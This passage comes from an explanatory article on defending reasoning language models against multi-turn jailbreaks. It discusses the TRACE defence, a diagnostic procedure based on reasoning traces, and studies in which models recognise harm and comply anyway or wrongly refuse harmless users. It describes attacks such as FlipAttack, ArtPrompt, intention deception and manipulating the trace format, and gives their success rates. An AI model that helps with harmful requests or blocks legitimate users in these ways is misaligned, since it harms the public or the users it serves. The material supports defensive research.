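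After one refusal, THRD locks the conversation and refuses every later message. A runner whose question about her own routine set off a false alarm would then get no advice about shoes either. XSTest can't measure this effect because it tests only single messages. On Qwen, THRD refused 2.8 percentage points more of XSTest's prompts than the undefended model did. If each alarming but harmless question carried an independent 2.8% risk of setting off the lock, someone who asked five of them would have a 13% chance of being locked out. The lock added little protection in the test on Llama, where removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%.

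The history check does far more for safety, since removing it raised that rate to 26.1%, but it is also the slowest part. On one consumer graphics card, it took 9.6 of the 15.2 seconds per turn on Qwen and 17.2 of the 22.2 on Llama. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the length of the history and suggest compressing it. That may save less time than they expect, because a card like this can probably read a few thousand tokens in a second or two. The check also has to extract the user's intent, identify the strategy and reach a judgement, so it probably spends much of its time generating text. Shortening its output, or merging it with the check on the latest message as they also suggest, looks more promising.

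The formula uses the previous turn's verdicts on the history and on the answer, so a developer could reduce the delay further by running both checks while the user reads and types. Only the score for the latest message would then delay the answer, and computing it took 3.7 seconds on Qwen and 3.3 on Llama.

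## Finding out why a trained model still fails

After all its training, the Llama version of TRACE still produced harmful content for about one in seven goals. The attack success rate measures only how often this happens. To look for the reason, a developer can read the trace, which shows what the model wrote about the user just before it answered. The trace doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its decision, so the developer also needs to test whether it affects the answer.

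### Labelling the trace and the answer

The diagnosis needs attack conversations, for which the tester knows the attacker's target, and harmless conversations on the same subjects. With attacks alone, the developer would never see the model refuse an innocent user. The steps are:

1. Save the trace and the answer at every turn.
2. Have a judge read the conversation so far and the trace, but not the answer, and record whether the trace notices a danger and acts on it.
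3. Have a judge read the conversation so far and the answer, but not the trace, and record whether the answer helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless.
4. Find the first turn that went wrong. Later failures often follow from it, because the model's own replies stay in the conversation.
5. At that turn, swap in a different trace and sample new answers, to see whether the trace makes any difference.

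Language models can judge traces and answers if people check a sample. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had two models score the traces and answers of 15 reasoning models. On 80 samples, the judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. For all 15 models, traces scored as more harmful than answers on average, so testing only the answers misses some problems.

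A "safe" label is too coarse for reasoning traces, because it also covers a trace that never identifies the danger. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is stricter, counting a sentence as safety-aware only if it recognises the harmful intent and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect.

The labels and the swap sort the failures into four kinds:

| Trace | Answer | Repair to try first |
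|---|---|---|
| Names the danger | Helps anyway | Check the answer before the user sees it |
| Finds an innocent goal | Helps with a harmful one | Judge the harm of the answer, whatever the goal |
| Suspects a harmless user | Refuses | Train on harmless conversations that look suspicious, and give limited help |
| Says anything at all | Stays the same when the trace changes, or gets worse as the trace gets longer | Shorten the trace, or repeat the request after it |

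### The trace names the danger and the answer helps anyway

Reasoning models can recognise harm and still comply, as the S1 model did with the sexist email. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, June 2026) measured how often this happens in long conversations, using three small open reasoning models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. The attacker, another small model, played an AI that wanted dangerous technical knowledge, such as unpublished software exploits, and kept pushing for 15 turns whatever the target replied. Three small open models labelled each reasoning trace and each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote.

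The study covered 450 conversations and 6,750 turns, under several system prompts. With the plainest prompt, which gave each model 450 turns, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Both safe | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.0 | 36.4 | 8.0 | 23.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini | 49.8 | 36.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen-4B-Thinking | 30.7 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 38.0 |

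Across all prompts, up to 13.8% of Qwen's turns had a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer. Kasu and colleagues write that the model often discusses the need to refuse in such traces.

In the table, about a quarter of each model's unsafe answers followed a safe trace. Qwen seems to do this more often mainly because it gives more unsafe answers of every kind. In the other three-quarters, the trace had already gone along with the attacker, so making the answer follow the trace would not have made it safe.

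The 13.8% is probably too high as an estimate of how often a model recognizes the danger and helps anyway, since traces that showed no recognition of it also counted as safe. The judges read each text without the surrounding conversation, which may have caused errors in either direction. The turns also aren't independent. Kasu and colleagues found that a model could get stuck repeating an unsafe answer, so Qwen's 57 such turns with the plainest prompt could come from as few as four conversations. The study used only one scenario, whose attacker asked openly for forbidden knowledge from the first message, so it provides little evidence about gradual escalation.

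*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to read from a model's internal state how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this signal dropped sharply as the reasoning ended, which suggests that the decision to refuse gets lost at that point. Better aligned models showed little or no drop.

More training in recognising danger won't help a model that already recognises it. Kasu and colleagues suggest checking the output instead, though they haven't tested this. A format like TRACE's would allow a simpler check, because it puts the action in a separate field that the software running the model can read. If the field is DECLINE, the software can send a fixed refusal instead of letting the model write an answer. If it is CAUTION, something still has to check that the answer stays general.

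A developer could also reward the model when its answer matches the action it wrote, which TRACE's rewards don't check directly. This can't be the only aim, because a model's answers would also match its actions perfectly if it approved harmful requests and then fulfilled them.

### The trace believes an innocent story

Other failures come from a reasoning trace that is wrong about the user. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) reports that attackers who pretend to have innocent intentions often succeed, even against the most capable commercial models. Whether better reasoning could prevent this depends on how much a conversation can reveal about the user.

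Reading a conversation should change the odds that a user means harm in this way:

odds after = odds before × P(messages | harmful user) / P(messages | harmless user)

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about running routes wants to track someone, and such a person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to ask the four questions about a stranger. Then about one in 20 people who ask those questions would be a stalker. That is worrying, but the other 19 would be harmless.

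Now suppose the stalker says the account is his own and asks only what its owner would ask. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the messages contain no evidence of his intentions. Reasoning for longer therefore can't help the model infer them.

The text of a conversation shows what information the user is asking for and whether the questions fit the user's story. A runner worried about her privacy should care about the settings that hide her start point. If the user ignores that advice and asks again which hours the house is empty, the story fits less well. The text can't show who is typing, who owns the account or what the user will do with the answer. The model should therefore write "the user says this is her account" in its trace rather than "she is checking her own account", which treats the claim as fact without evidence.

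The developer can test whether a missed attack was detectable by mixing it with harmless conversations and asking people who don't know the target to pick it out. If they can, the model overlooked something and training may help. If they can't, training on that example would only teach the model to be suspicious of everyone.

Models can overlook a request when its parts are scattered through a text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) put harmful requests into texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. When the request appeared word for word, the models behaved safely at least 95% of the time on average. When they had to piece the same request together from scattered fragments, they behaved safely much less often, and the gap widened as the texts got longer. Training on goals spread over several messages could help, because the fragments that reveal the goal are in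 the text.

For the stalker with the perfect story, the developer has to decide what the model may tell someone whose intentions it can't know. Let p be the probability that the user means harm, B the benefit of an answer to a harmless user, and H the damage if a harmful user gets it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and hardly any story could make a stranger trustworthy enough. If H is a tenth of B, the cut-off is 91%, and the model can answer almost anyone. The user's goal matters only between these extremes. Outside that range, it is safer to judge the harm the answer could do, because an attacker controls the story but not how the information can be used.

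Judging the answer also catches harm that the user didn't intend, which a model can cause even when it reads the user's intent correctly. In an example from *Chain of Risk*, a user asked the open model GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. In its reasoning trace, the model treated this as a creative task about a fictional world, which may well have been all the user wanted, but its answer gave instructions for making real bombs.

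The same principle helps with the runner's question about her own account. She already knows when she goes running, so a method for working out absences from a list of runs is little use to her. The model can leave it out and explain the privacy settings.

### The trace suspects a harmless user

In another invented conversation, a woman writes that her father has dementia and lives with her, that some days she could strangle him, and that she wonders how other carers cope. In the second message, she says he forgets he has taken his sleeping tablets and takes them again. In the third, she asks what too many would do to a man of his age. In the fourth, she says he may have had a double dose tonight and asks how many are dangerous.

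In a suspicious trace, the model could treat this as gradual escalation from a wish to hurt the father to a question about a lethal dose. In a better trace, it would recognise the first remark as a common expression from a tired carer and note that each question follows from the father's forgetfulness.

The remark can influence later turns even if the model analyses the conversation afresh each time. It may have made the model answer the second message stiffly, perhaps with a warning about abuse. That warning stays in the conversation and looks like further evidence of danger, though the user did nothing new to cause it.

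TRACE's instructions could make this worse. They tell the model to treat persistent rewording after repeated refusals as a strong sign of an attack, which makes sense against tools like Crescendomation. But a carer who is refused by mistake will naturally explain herself again, which could count against her.

To test for this, the developer can delete the remark, leave the rest unchanged and run the last turn again. If DECLINE changes to ALLOW or CAUTION, the remark caused the refusal, and a person can judge whether it should have. If not, the developer can train on pairs of conversations that contain the same remark, one in which the rest is harmless and one in which the user turns out to mean it. TRACE's good over-refusal scores are weak evidence on this point because they come from single prompts.

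Limited help is often better here than a refusal, which could delay treatment. The model can tell the carer to call emergency services or a poison line now, have the packet ready, and watch for signs such as slow breathing or difficulty waking him. It can leave out the number of tablets, because she needs medical help more than the number, and someone planning a poisoning would learn almost nothing from the rest.

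Limited help reduces the possible damage much more than the benefit. Suppose a full answer has a benefit of 1 for a carer and does 10 units of damage if the user intends harm. By the formula, the model should then give it only if the chance of harmful intent is below 9%. If the limited answer has a benefit of 0.8 and does 0.4 units of damage, the cut-off rises to 67%, so the model can badly misjudge the user and still give a reasonable answer.

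Miah and colleagues build some of this into TRACE. Its instructions class an outright refusal at a risk score of 3 as an over-reaction. In one published example, an attacker who wanted malware that disables antivirus software asked how new malware gets past such software. The model chose CAUTION, described ten types of technique in general terms and ended with advice on defence. That answer would have given a student with the same question much of what they needed.

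But the carer's question might well get a 4, because a natural answer would include the dangerous dose. TRACE's rewards for DECLINE favour bare refusals over useful alternatives, so a developer who finds many failures like this one should probably change those rewards first.

Limited help is also risky, because it keeps the conversation going and a patient attacker can gain a little from each reply. For subjects such as biological weapons, even fairly general help may be too much.

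### The trace doesn't control the answer

The repairs so far assume that the answer depends on the trace. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the answers of four open reasoning models mostly didn't depend on it. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first token of the trace could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time.

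They then had each model write eight traces per prompt, cut each trace off after a fifth of its length, and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. If a share q of the answers are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome still is. It is 1 for an even split, 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5, and 0 if all the answers agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so the remaining four-fifths of the trace rarely changed the outcome.

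Some traces appeared to switch from reasons to refuse to reasons to help, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. When one did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the reasoning. Existing training methods, including STAIR, mostly made the models more likely to refuse and didn't reliably increase the effect of their reasoning on their answers.

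Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that on some reasoning problems the final answer can be read from the model's internal state before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. When they reversed a decision by altering the model's internal state, the trace often contained reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

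An early decision isn't always a bad one, because many prompts are so plainly harmful or harmless that a model can tell without deliberating. In a conversation, the model has also read every message before it writes the first token of the trace, so it may already have connected them. A model could therefore track cumulative intent without writing about it, which matters for the case for written reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested only single prompts, and none of their models used TRACE's structured analysis, so it is unclear how far their finding applies to TRACE.

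Swapping traces would show whether the model's answer follows its trace. At a turn where the model gave a harmful answer, the tester keeps the conversation but replaces the trace with one that names the user's goal correctly and chooses DECLINE, then samples 20 answers. If nearly all are refusals, the answer follows the trace, and the developer should work on how the model writes its traces. If most are still harmful, the trace has little effect on the answer. Undefended GPT-4.1-mini resisted nearly every attack when Yeo and colleagues gave it Intent-FT traces, so the text of a trace can strongly affect the answer in some models.

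If swapping the trace never changes the answer, users are waiting for it needlessly, and the developer could try training the model to answer without it. Getting the model to use the trace is harder. Training on conversations in which the first impression is wrong seems a sensible start, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### Longer reasoning

A trace can also do harm simply by being long. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, a September study, gave models 520 harmful prompts with reasoning switched off, and again with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. They sent the prompts plain and with three single-message jailbreaks. FlipAttack flips the text of the request, PAP uses persuasion, and ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of characters. The table shows the share of prompts that two of the models refused, in per cent:

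| Attack | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | GLM-4.6, reasoning off | GLM-4.6, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 99.81 | 100.00 | 99.73 |
| FlipAttack | 92.31 | 57.42 | 95.19 | 70.58 |
| PAP | 85.57 | 73.07 | 90.38 | 84.04 |
| ArtPrompt | 46.35 | 40.00 | 58.08 | 39.62 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to plain requests, but it weakened both models against every jailbreak. Wu and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights always add up to 1, so each token of the trace takes some weight from the user's request and the developer's rules. If each earlier token gets a score s, the share left for the input is

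Σ_input exp(s) / (Σ_input exp(s) + Σ_trace exp(s))

and the second sum grows with the trace.

Their fix is to repeat the input after the reasoning trace, which puts it close to the answer again. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the refusal rate by 7.15 points against FlipAttack, 7.12 against ArtPrompt and 0.58 against PAP. That undoes only about a fifth of the damage from FlipAttack and almost none from PAP, so attention is probably not the whole explanation. Reasoning may also help a model decode a flipped request that it would otherwise fail to understand.

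These were all single prompts. Much of the paper's other evidence for "alignment collapse" comes from accuracy on maths and logic problems with distracting text added, which doesn't measure safety. TRACE's traces average between 251 and 687 tokens, so they should crowd out the input less than traces that can run to 4,096. But its rubric is at the start of the prompt, and in a long conversation thousands of tokens separate it from the answer. A developer could repeat the latest message and the rule for the chosen action after the trace, and test whether this reduces failures in late turns.

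Long conversations don't seem to make reasoning models less reliable in general. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (February 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman asked nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times, for example by asking whether it was sure, claiming that most people disagreed or suggesting a wrong answer. All except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, though the differences were modest.

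The study tests whether models stick to facts under pressure and includes no harmful requests. Giving up a correct answer because a user insists partly resembles giving up a refusal, but a model could stick to correct answers about chemistry and still help a persistent attacker.

The paper also lists "reasoning fatigue" among the causes of failure, but the term is a name for the model's repeated switching between right and wrong answers. For all nine models, the tables show the same number of fatigue failures as conversations with this switching. The fatigue count therefore doesn't explain the switching or give direct evidence that long reasoning weakens a model.

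### Attacks on the trace itself

Miah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also exploit TRACE's fixed format by manipulating the analysis or avoiding the cues. Their paper prints the full instructions, so anyone can study them. Jailbreaks have already overridden the simpler instructions of Intention Analysis.

In the labels, a successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary misreading, with an innocent goal in the trace and harmful content in the answer. Warning signs would include a trace that repeats a verdict from the user's message and a cluster of missed attacks with empty cue lists. The software can remove any text in user messages that imitates the markers around the analysis. Attackers who avoid the cues are harder to block, because they only have to choose different words. Miah and colleagues recommend regularly checking the list of cues against new attacks.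 A developer should also run the tests with an attacking model that has been given the rubric.
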